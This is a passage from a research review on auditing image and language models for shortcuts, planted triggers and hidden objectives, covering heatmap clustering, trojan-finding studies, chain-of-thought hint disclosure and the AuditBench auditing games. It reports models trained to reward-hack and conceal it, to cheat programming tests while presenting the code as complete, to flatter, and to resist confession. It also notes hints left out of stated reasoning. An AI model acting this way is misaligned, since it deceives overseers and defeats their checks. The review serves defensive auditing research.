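Let *S* be the table of these similarities, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others. SpRAy computes the matrix *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and finds the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per heatmap, so ten eigenvectors describe each heatmap with ten numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Strongly linked heatmaps get similar numbers, which makes clusters easier to find.

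The user can also estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. If the heatmaps formed three fully separate groups, three eigenvalues would be 0. Real groups overlap a little, so the user looks for a gap after the first few small values. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this gap to rank the classes of a large dataset, so people can inspect the most suspicious ones first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses it to pick out well-separated groups of brain scans, and averages the heatmaps within each group.

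A person then judges whether each cluster reflects a valid strategy. Many users skip automatic clustering and outline clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar items close together.

SpRAy can also use scores from a layer inside the network instead of pixel scores. This could help with cues such as a colour cast or a blur, which cover the same pixels as the legitimate features and so don't stand out on an ordinary heatmap.

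### A test with very few exceptions

Several methods for repairing models that rely on shortcuts require labels showing which training images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply those labels. They planted cues in four datasets and also used a fifth, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where follicle size naturally correlates with stage of development.

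Each planted dataset had 1,000 images, half in each class. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the correlation, which left ten exceptions per class (eight for training and two for validation). In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class followed the correlation, while the other class had equal numbers of images with and without the cue.

The trained networks depended heavily on most of the cues. On the symmetric version of the simplest dataset, accuracy fell from 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation to 51.1% on balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%. For tissue images, it fell from 99.0% to 55.3%.

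The table shows how many of the exceptions SpRAy separated from the other images. The counts are calculated from the group sizes and label accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| Task | Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 19 of 20, plus 2 wrong images | 9 of 10, none wrong |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 13 of 20, plus 29 wrong images | No usable clusters |
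| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 8 of 10 in one class, plus 3 wrong images; no usable clusters in the other | 9 of 10, plus 2 wrong images |
| Blond or not | Sex | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |
| Early or later follicle | Follicle size (natural) | 162 of 239, plus 75 wrong images | Not applicable |

(The paper's text names the symmetric version of the smiling task as the one that failed, but its tables give results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

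SpRAy worked very well for background brightness but performed worse as the cue became more complex. The watermark result is surprising because watermarks are a standard demonstration of the method, but in this dataset every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Delzer and Bender also suspect that the ten exceptions were too few and too different from one another to form a recognisable pattern. A larger dataset with the same correlation would have more exceptions and might give better results.

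Requiring accurate labels is also a stricter test than requiring an auditor to discover the cue. An auditor could discover it by noticing that one cluster has unusually bold watermarks, even if the cluster is incomplete. But this wouldn't have been easy in the smiling task, because only six of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy labelled as having a bold watermark actually had one.

In two cases SpRAy grouped the images by something nobody had planted. Some of the tissue images, all in one class, had a black bar across them. In the hair-colour dataset, the clusters often followed the background colour. These features may be real shortcuts that an auditor would want to know about, or false alarms, since heatmaps often highlight conspicuous features that a model ignores. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not investigate them further.

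### How much the tuning matters

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms and varied the layer that supplied the scores, the number of eigenvectors and how they prepared the heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the results in the table come from clusters they outlined by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, while layers near the output usually worked best for the other cues. How clear the heatmaps looked did not reliably predict how good the clusters were.

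They report finding acceptable clusters for some datasets only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that a practitioner who didn't know about the cue could reproduce the result. The experimenters knew what the right grouping looked like, so they could stop tuning when they saw it. An auditor without that knowledge would get many maps with different groupings and have no way to tell which one to trust. UMAP, for instance, tended to break the largest group into several clusters, which an auditor could easily mistake for several strategies.

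The table is therefore closer to a test where the cue is known, and an auditor who didn't know the cue would probably have a higher miss rate. Delzer and Bender also ran SpRAy only on the networks trained with the cue, so their results give no false alarm rate.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get good labels without perfect clusters. Developers and medical experts first inspect images or internal features that an automatic method has flagged as outliers. After finding a few images with a suspicious cue, they compute a direction *v* for it, as for a concept score, and score every other image by *v* · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of image *x*. The experts check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and compute the direction again.

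Pahde and colleagues report finding both planted and natural shortcuts in four medical datasets. The repeated scoring should greatly reduce labelling work, but it starts only after someone has recognised the cue. Looking for outliers is also a questionable way to find a strong shortcut, because if nearly every image in a class has the cue, the model normally relies on it and the outliers are the images without it.

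### Synthesised images and planted triggers

Heatmap clustering can only show how a model treats images that the auditor already has. Synthesis tools instead construct an input that produces a chosen output. The simplest kind, feature visualisation, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to find

*x** = argmax_*x* [ *f*_c(*x*) − *R*(*x*) ]

where *f*_c(*x*) is the model's score for class *c* and *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural. A related method optimises a small patch, which it pastes into many real images at random positions. A patch that raises the score for "bullfrog" almost anywhere should show something that the model associates with bullfrogs.

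*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether synthesised images help people find planted triggers. A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a feature that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. The researchers altered or relabelled a few training images to plant twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

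| Type of trigger | Example | Training images affected, per trigger | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of a jaguar's coat makes any image a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The first test covered 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did, which is consistent with the false alarms in other heatmap experiments.

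They then compared nine synthesis methods, two of them new. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and participants saw the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. There were 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine methods together.

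The best single method helped people identify the triggers 49% of the time. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of them. Two of the best methods adjust an image generator instead of individual pixels, so that the patches look more like real things. Another, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real images for those that the model represents most like the synthetic patches.

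People did best overall when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, the network that matches images with text, but people did better and were more consistent.

These rates are higher than an auditor should expect. The experimenters gave each method the class the trigger led to and, if the trigger worked on only one class of image, that class too. An auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes. The participants also had the right answer in front of them, whereas an auditor would have to look at a distorted image and think of "fork" unaided.

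### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that invited other researchers to beat the 49%. The test used the same twelve triggers and eight-option questions, with 100 new participants for each entry. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of one of the generator methods. Their entry ranked ahead of three other successful ones, according to the competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Across the original study and the competition, several methods helped people find all the patch and natural-object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

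The second part of the competition was closer to an unknown-cue test. The network also contained four secret natural-object triggers, which entrants could use any method to guess, without a list of options. Two of the five entries identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Four entries found the chair, even though it worked on only 17.6% of images.

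The entrants had some help, since they knew that there were four triggers and that each was a natural object. The competition report describes only the triggers as secret, so the entrants probably also knew which classes were affected.

Both entries that found all four planted shortcuts compared the altered network with a normal one. The winning method, by Yun and colleagues, looks for differences between the two networks' predictions. The other, TextCAVs, represents a concept with a word instead of images. It converts the word into a direction inside the network, measures how sensitive a class is to that direction, and ranks words by how much more sensitive the altered network is than the normal one. A language model supplied the initial list of words.

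Comparing the networks removes the many legitimate associations that would otherwise hide the trigger. The entry that used feature visualisation had this problem, because maximising the class score tended to bring out the class's ordinary features. An auditor can make the same comparison if a developer has fine-tuned a public model and the original is still available. But if a model learned its shortcut during its original training, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

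### How a trigger differs from a shortcut

Unlike a trigger, which is rare in the training data and makes the model wrong when present, a shortcut is common and usually leads the model to the right answer, so the errors come when it is missing or appears with the wrong class. Finding triggers and finding shortcuts therefore call for different tools. Ordinary test data contain many examples of a shortcut such as a chest drain but are unlikely to contain a trigger such as a smiley patch, so neither a slice finder nor SpRAy could find that trigger.

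Synthesis tools probably reveal triggers more easily than shortcuts. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create an especially strong association, which may make it much easier to find than an ordinary fault. A trigger also looks out of place. A fork in an image meant to represent "cicada" is obviously suspicious, whereas most people would expect to see water in an image meant to represent "waterbird". The natural-object triggers are the most realistic of the three types, because the association is weaker and the cue is an ordinary object, but the object is still unrelated to the class it triggers.

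### Can a visualisation show that a model is abnormal?

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested triggers and shortcuts in the same experiment, and a tool's success on one did not predict its success on the other. They tested only whether a tool's pictures looked different for an abnormal model, not whether anyone could identify the cause. They used 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and 24 abnormal ones. Of the abnormal networks, six had triggers and four had learned a shortcut from training images, 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of which had the number of the correct class printed in the corner.

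They tested four heatmap methods and one synthesis method, caricatures. A caricature of an image *x* is a new image *x*′ that maximises ⟨*a*(*x*′), *a*(*x*)⟩, where *a* is the activity of one of the network's layers. It exaggerates whatever that layer represents about the original image. For each picture, Denain and Steinhardt calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from the normal models' pictures) / (average distance between two normal models' pictures)

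The distance measures how different two images look to people. The denominator measures how much pictures vary between clean models, a baseline that the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues lacked. A tool detects an abnormal model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary test images is higher than every normal model's.

In a second test, they checked whether the anomaly score was higher for images with the trigger or the printed number than for images without. The last two columns give the AUC for this test, where 0.5 is chance and values from 0.4 to 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance. The ranges cover the models and, for caricatures, seven layers.

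| Tool | Trigger models detected | Shortcut models detected | AUC, images with the trigger | AUC, images with the shortcut cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.37–0.93 | 0.39–0.77 |

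Caricatures detected every model with a trigger but only one with a shortcut, while integrated gradients did almost the reverse. All four heatmap methods identified images with triggers almost perfectly but did much worse on images with the printed number. So a good result on planted triggers is weak evidence that a tool can find shortcuts.

Denain and Steinhardt found that integrated gradients could detect all four shortcut models from images without the printed number, with each of the three distance measures they tried. Like the classifier experiment of Cardozo and colleagues, this suggests that a shortcut can change a model's heatmaps even when the cue is absent. But the auditor would need a dozen normal models trained in the same way, and would learn only that something was unusual about the model.

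Using their main distance measure, Denain and Steinhardt found that no tool detected the three models trained without any images of one class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces. All the tools detected most of the models whose training had drastically changed their behaviour, but those models' test accuracy was usually low enough to reveal that something was wrong.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so they treat failures as strong evidence against a tool and successes as weak evidence for it. Normal models in practice differ in more ways than the test models, which differed only in their starting point, and this extra variation would make an abnormal model harder to pick out. Half of the trigger models were also unusually easy to detect because the trigger had affected 30% to 50% of their training data.

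### Generated images in newer tests

Image generators can now realistically alter a photograph or scan, which avoids the problem of unrecognisable synthetic images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* used one to audit classifiers trained at ten strengths of correlation between the X-ray view and the diagnosis, from 0.50 to 0.95. For each test image, the researchers compared the classifier's output on the original, on a version with the view changed, and on a control image altered randomly without the generator. The control helps separate reliance on the view from general sensitivity to altered images. The test, which targeted a cue known in advance, revealed reliance that did not show in the accuracy figures.

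The automated agent of Li and colleagues chooses what to change itself. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model or a list of possible answers, so this test is closer to an auditor's task than the trigger tests are. When the dependence was strong, a language model that compared descriptions with the true ones picked the agent's over those of three simpler methods 59% to 62% of the time. That is a fairly modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

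The agent did worse when a dependence ran against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues think the underlying language model's learned associations may limit the hypotheses the agent generates. This matters for auditing because a language model would probably also fail to suggest some of the shortcuts that people don't anticipate.

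Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that each depended on two attributes. Five required both, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the agent identified both attributes in four of these classifiers. The other five required only one of the two, and the agent identified both attributes in one of these classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops looking once it finds an attribute that explains the scores.

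## Controlled tests on text classifiers and language models

Planted cues work much the same way in text as in images, except that the cues are words rather than tags or stripes. Auditors can also read a language model's written reasoning and ask it questions about itself. In controlled tests, the right word-level heatmap finds a simple planted word almost every time, but written reasoning often omits a cue that changed the answer. Auditors who aren't told what to look for succeed much less often, and their success depends heavily on how the experimenters trained the model.

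### Word-level heatmaps

Bastings and colleagues planted their invented tokens in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Besides the single token and the ordered pair, they used a "token in context", which determines the label only if a second invented token is also in the text.

To plant an ordered pair, they copied random training texts, inserted the two tokens at random places, and labeled each copy according to their order. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. They also inserted one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model could not treat an invented token as a sign of an altered text.

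They trained two kinds of classifier, an LSTM (an older design that processes text in sequence) and BERT (a transformer, the design behind today's language models). Both represent each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient gives a slope for each number, so a heatmap method has to combine these slopes into one score per token. It can take their length as a vector, √(Σ *g*²), or their average, in which positive and negative slopes cancel out. It can also multiply each slope by its number and add up the results, which is called "gradient times input".

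The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. The ranges cover the three datasets and, for two-token cues, both types. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table shows results from one of the better settings.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
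| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

No method was best in every test. For BERT, the length of the gradient was almost perfect, but the average of the same gradient was poor. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A perfect score on single tokens didn't carry over to pairs, so testing only the simplest shortcut can make a method look much better than it is.

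Results also depended on small settings. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. For single planted tokens in full film reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the blank, 0.59 with all zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Bastings and colleagues think a poor choice of settings also explains why other researchers, who had used averages, found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

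A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token cue can mean that the heatmap usually finds one token and misses the other. On the Wikipedia comments, a user ranking tokens by the LSTM's gradient lengths would have had to read an average of 13 tokens to find both tokens of an ordered pair, and 26 for a token in context. With BERT, the average was 2 in both cases.

These are good results for BERT, but they come from a known-cue test, and both measures were calculated only on shortcut models, so there is no false alarm rate. The invented tokens would also be easy to recognise on a heatmap, whereas an ordinary word might not look suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, four methods explain the same prediction about a film review. One ranks "eastwood" as the most important word in the sentence, two rank it as the least important and one places it in between. A developer who suspected that the model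 relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

Some shortcuts aren't tied to a particular word that a tool could highlight. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants cues of adjustable strength in writing style and in the concepts a text discusses, as well as in single words and their synonyms. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

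### Tracing a planted name through the network

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as the planted cue. They added one arbitrarily chosen actor's name to some positive film reviews and another's to some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews.

Very few examples were enough to plant the shortcut. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the label. In Bastings and colleagues' data, by comparison, a sixth of the examples contained the full cue.

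Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where the model processes the name. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name, and stored each component's activity from the second run. Then they repeated the first run, replacing one component's activity with its stored value. If the output changed substantially, that component carried part of the name's effect.

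Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the last layers. Early layers retrieved information about the name, and these heads then used it to push the output towards a label. To check this, the researchers transferred the pathway's activity from a run with the "negative" actor to a run with a neutral name. The actor's name had lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 percentage points, and the transfer reproduced 11.0 of those points, so the pathway accounts for a little more than half of the effect.

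Path patching requires the experimenter to know the cue, because somebody has to supply the neutral version. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore turned what they had learned into a heatmap method that doesn't need one, called head-based token attribution. It selects the heads that most favour one label over the other, and scores each token *i* by

score(*i*) = Σ_*h* *A*_h(*i*) · *d*_h(*i*)

where the sum runs over the selected heads *h*, *A*_h(*i*) is how much attention the head pays to the token, and *d*_h(*i*) is how strongly the information it takes from that token favours one label.

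They tested it on 1,000 positive reviews, once with the "negative" actor's name and once with a random name. This is a fairer comparison than scoring invented tokens, because a method that highlights every name would fail. The new method and LIME separated planted from random names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which would make it easier to set a threshold without knowing which names were planted. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000.

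Contradictory names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points with the selected heads on and 6 points with them off. Switching the heads off changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. But the researchers scored only the position where they knew the name to be. An auditor without that knowledge would have to look at the scores of every word in many reviews and notice that one actor kept coming up.

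### Hints planted in prompts

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If this text reliably mentioned whatever influenced the answer, an auditor could find an unknown cue by reading it. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young repeated the test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

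Each model first answers a question without a hint. It then answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hint counts as having influenced the model if the answer changes to that option. Among the influenced answers,

disclosure rate = answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Each model answered each version only once, so some answers could have changed by chance. This was probably rare, because when a hint just moved the wrong option to the top of the list, only 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. The hints given in words changed about a third of the answers.

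Young scored the reasoning in two ways. A language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a pipeline searched for keywords, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of judges.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosure, judge | Disclosure, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
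| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the judge's count, disclosure averaged 69.7% across the models and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. The two scores differ most for the professor, apparently because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued for the answer on other grounds. A passing mention could still give an auditor something to test, but in a long chain of thought the auditor couldn't tell it apart from the other details that the model repeats from the question.

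Absolute disclosure rates depend heavily on the set-up. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was broader, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

Which text the auditor can read also matters. Using keywords alone, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by a hint and found that 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought and 11.8% did not acknowledge it at all. In a test of closed models on medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude acknowledged misleading hints in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. All three followed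 most of these hints, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

Models mention less conspicuous cues less often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models cues about which of two options to prefer. Every model disclosed acting on the preference less often when the cue implied it rather than stating it, and less often when the cue appeared in a software tool's output rather than in the user's message. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when the hint plainly gave the answer, but were more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation, which they had to work through.

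Experimenters add hints to prompts after training, so hints are not strictly shortcuts. Some are also reasonable evidence, since an expert's opinion is often right. Two results that Young cites are closer to real shortcuts, and they are more discouraging. In a test on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, which are more like shortcuts because shortcuts usually lead a model to the right answer. Chen and colleagues also studied models that used hints more because reinforcement learning had rewarded it. There the hint was a cue learned in training, and the models disclosed using it less than 2% of the time.

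*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A chain of thought is a compressed report, so it can leave out a hint and still accurately describe the rest of what the model did. It can also mention a hint that had no effect. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but an auditor looking for an unknown cue still learns nothing about it from a chain of thought that omits it, whatever the reason.

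### Searching for biases that models do not mention

Researchers can also change the input and check whether the decision changes, instead of reading the model's reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for language models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions.

A language model reads 30 of the applications and lists attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. The model under test decides on both. If *n*₊ is the number of pairs in which it accepts only the version with the attribute, and *n*₋ the number in which it accepts only the other version, then

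effect = (*n*₊ − *n*₋) / number of pairs

The procedure reports a bias if *n*₊ and *n*₋ differ statistically significantly after correcting for the number of attributes tested, and if the model cites the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Over 2,500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In the rest, it used the same financial details to justify opposite decisions.

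Across seven models, the search recovered gender and race biases that researchers had already found by hand. It also found some they had not, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formal writing in loan applications. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Nobody had planted these biases, and the experimenters did not supply the attributes, so this is evidence that an automated search can find unexpected biases. The effects depend on how well the language model can rewrite an application to change one attribute without changing anything else. A separate check removed 42% of the proposed attributes because the rewritten versions also differed in other ways.

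Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases by instructing a model in its system prompt to favour or disfavour an attribute. In 40 cases they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the procedure found 34 of these biases (85%). In another 40 they told the model to state the bias openly, and the procedure correctly excluded them all. The six misses occurred because the check for disclosure misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. In all six, the language model that suggests candidate attributes had proposed the right one, so the detection rate for unexpected cues is probably below 85%. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure can't detect a bias that this language model doesn't propose.

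### Auditing games

In a blind audit, or auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams identified the objective.

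This objective is closely related to a shortcut, because the model pursues whatever earns a high score instead of what the score is supposed to measure. The success of three out of four teams is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It identified the objective in 13% of attempts. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on a new model.

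Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The search helps when a behaviour comes from particular documents, because an investigator who finds them can read about the behaviour directly. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model cannot search the training data.

Anthropic tested two other agents, and their results show that knowing what to look for helps. One receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with the model. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

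### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as something evaluators had observed in the model.

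They then trained all the models not to confess, again in two ways. In the first, they took conversations in which an attempt to extract a confession had worked, removed the confession from the answer, and trained a model on the edited conversations. The second, KTO, also penalised the original answers containing the confessions, and produced models that confessed less.

Most of the 14 behaviours are quirks rather than shortcuts. A model that flatters its users or subtly favours Russia's interests is not using an illegitimate cue to get an answer right. The behaviour closest to a shortcut is writing code to pass the specific tests of an impossible programming problem, then presenting it as a complete solution. Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. This behaviour depends on a cue in the input, but the cue, like a trigger, does not help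 the model do its task.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fairly cheap model. The agent could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools get the model to produce text that an ordinary chat would not. Text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. The investigator could use each tool directly or through a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

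| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

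The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped only on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models that had learned from demonstrations, they made no real difference to those with the weaker training against confession and lowered success by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training.

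Text completion with the helper found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of audits of the models that learned from documents. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour should reproduce similar text when it continues a passage. User sampling worked in a similar way on the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. Plain chat rarely revealed the behaviour, and none of the interpretability tools helped.

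The most successful tools recover traces of the training data through the model itself. This helps an auditor who can't see the data, but it probably makes planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training. No document in the training data describes a shortcut like the chest drain, so the model would have no such text to reproduce.

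### Why investigators miss evidence in front of them

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, in two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried text completion. When the agent could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

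Tools can also distract the agent. Altering a model's activity to make it more honest often leads it to report faults it doesn't have, and the agent then wastes time on them. With Petri's summaries, the agent asked about a third as many questions of its own. It found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 using chat alone.

The remaining difficulty is forming the right hypothesis. Cheating on programming tests is the behaviour most like a shortcut. For the model that does this, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator agent did not recognise this strong clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing solutions to fit the tests.

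The same tool worked better on a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about specific laws, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. However, this was one of six behaviours the team had used while developing their tools. Text completion and prefilling with the helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

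Some of these failures are probably specific to the agent. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the tools more sensibly, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the helper to matter less as agents improve. But a better agent might still not think of the right explanation if nobody had suggested it.

### False alarms and weak behaviours

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates don't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests this with a blind auditor, which reads a model's answers to questions about hidden goals. The auditor has no list of possible behaviours, and either describes a hidden behaviour or concludes that there is none.

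The original Llama model has no planted behaviour, but the auditor correctly concluded this in only 49% of cases under one prompt and 53% under another. The auditor rarely reached that conclusion under a third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal. Its false reports mostly described vague, harmless-sounding goals that could apply to almost any model.

If hidden behaviours are uncommon, a false alarm rate of about half would make most reports wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor reports something for all ten. It would also report something for about 45 of the other 90, so more than four in five reports would be wrong.

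The same work tested whether an auditor learns more from a "student", a second model trained to imitate the suspect model. When the auditor read only three answers, its description was at least partly right for 78% of the students and 38% of the suspect models. But when it read 50 answers to the same direct question, it identified the exact behaviour in 49% of cases with the students and 62% with the suspect models. The students therefore seem to reveal the general behaviour in fewer answers but lose some of the detail.

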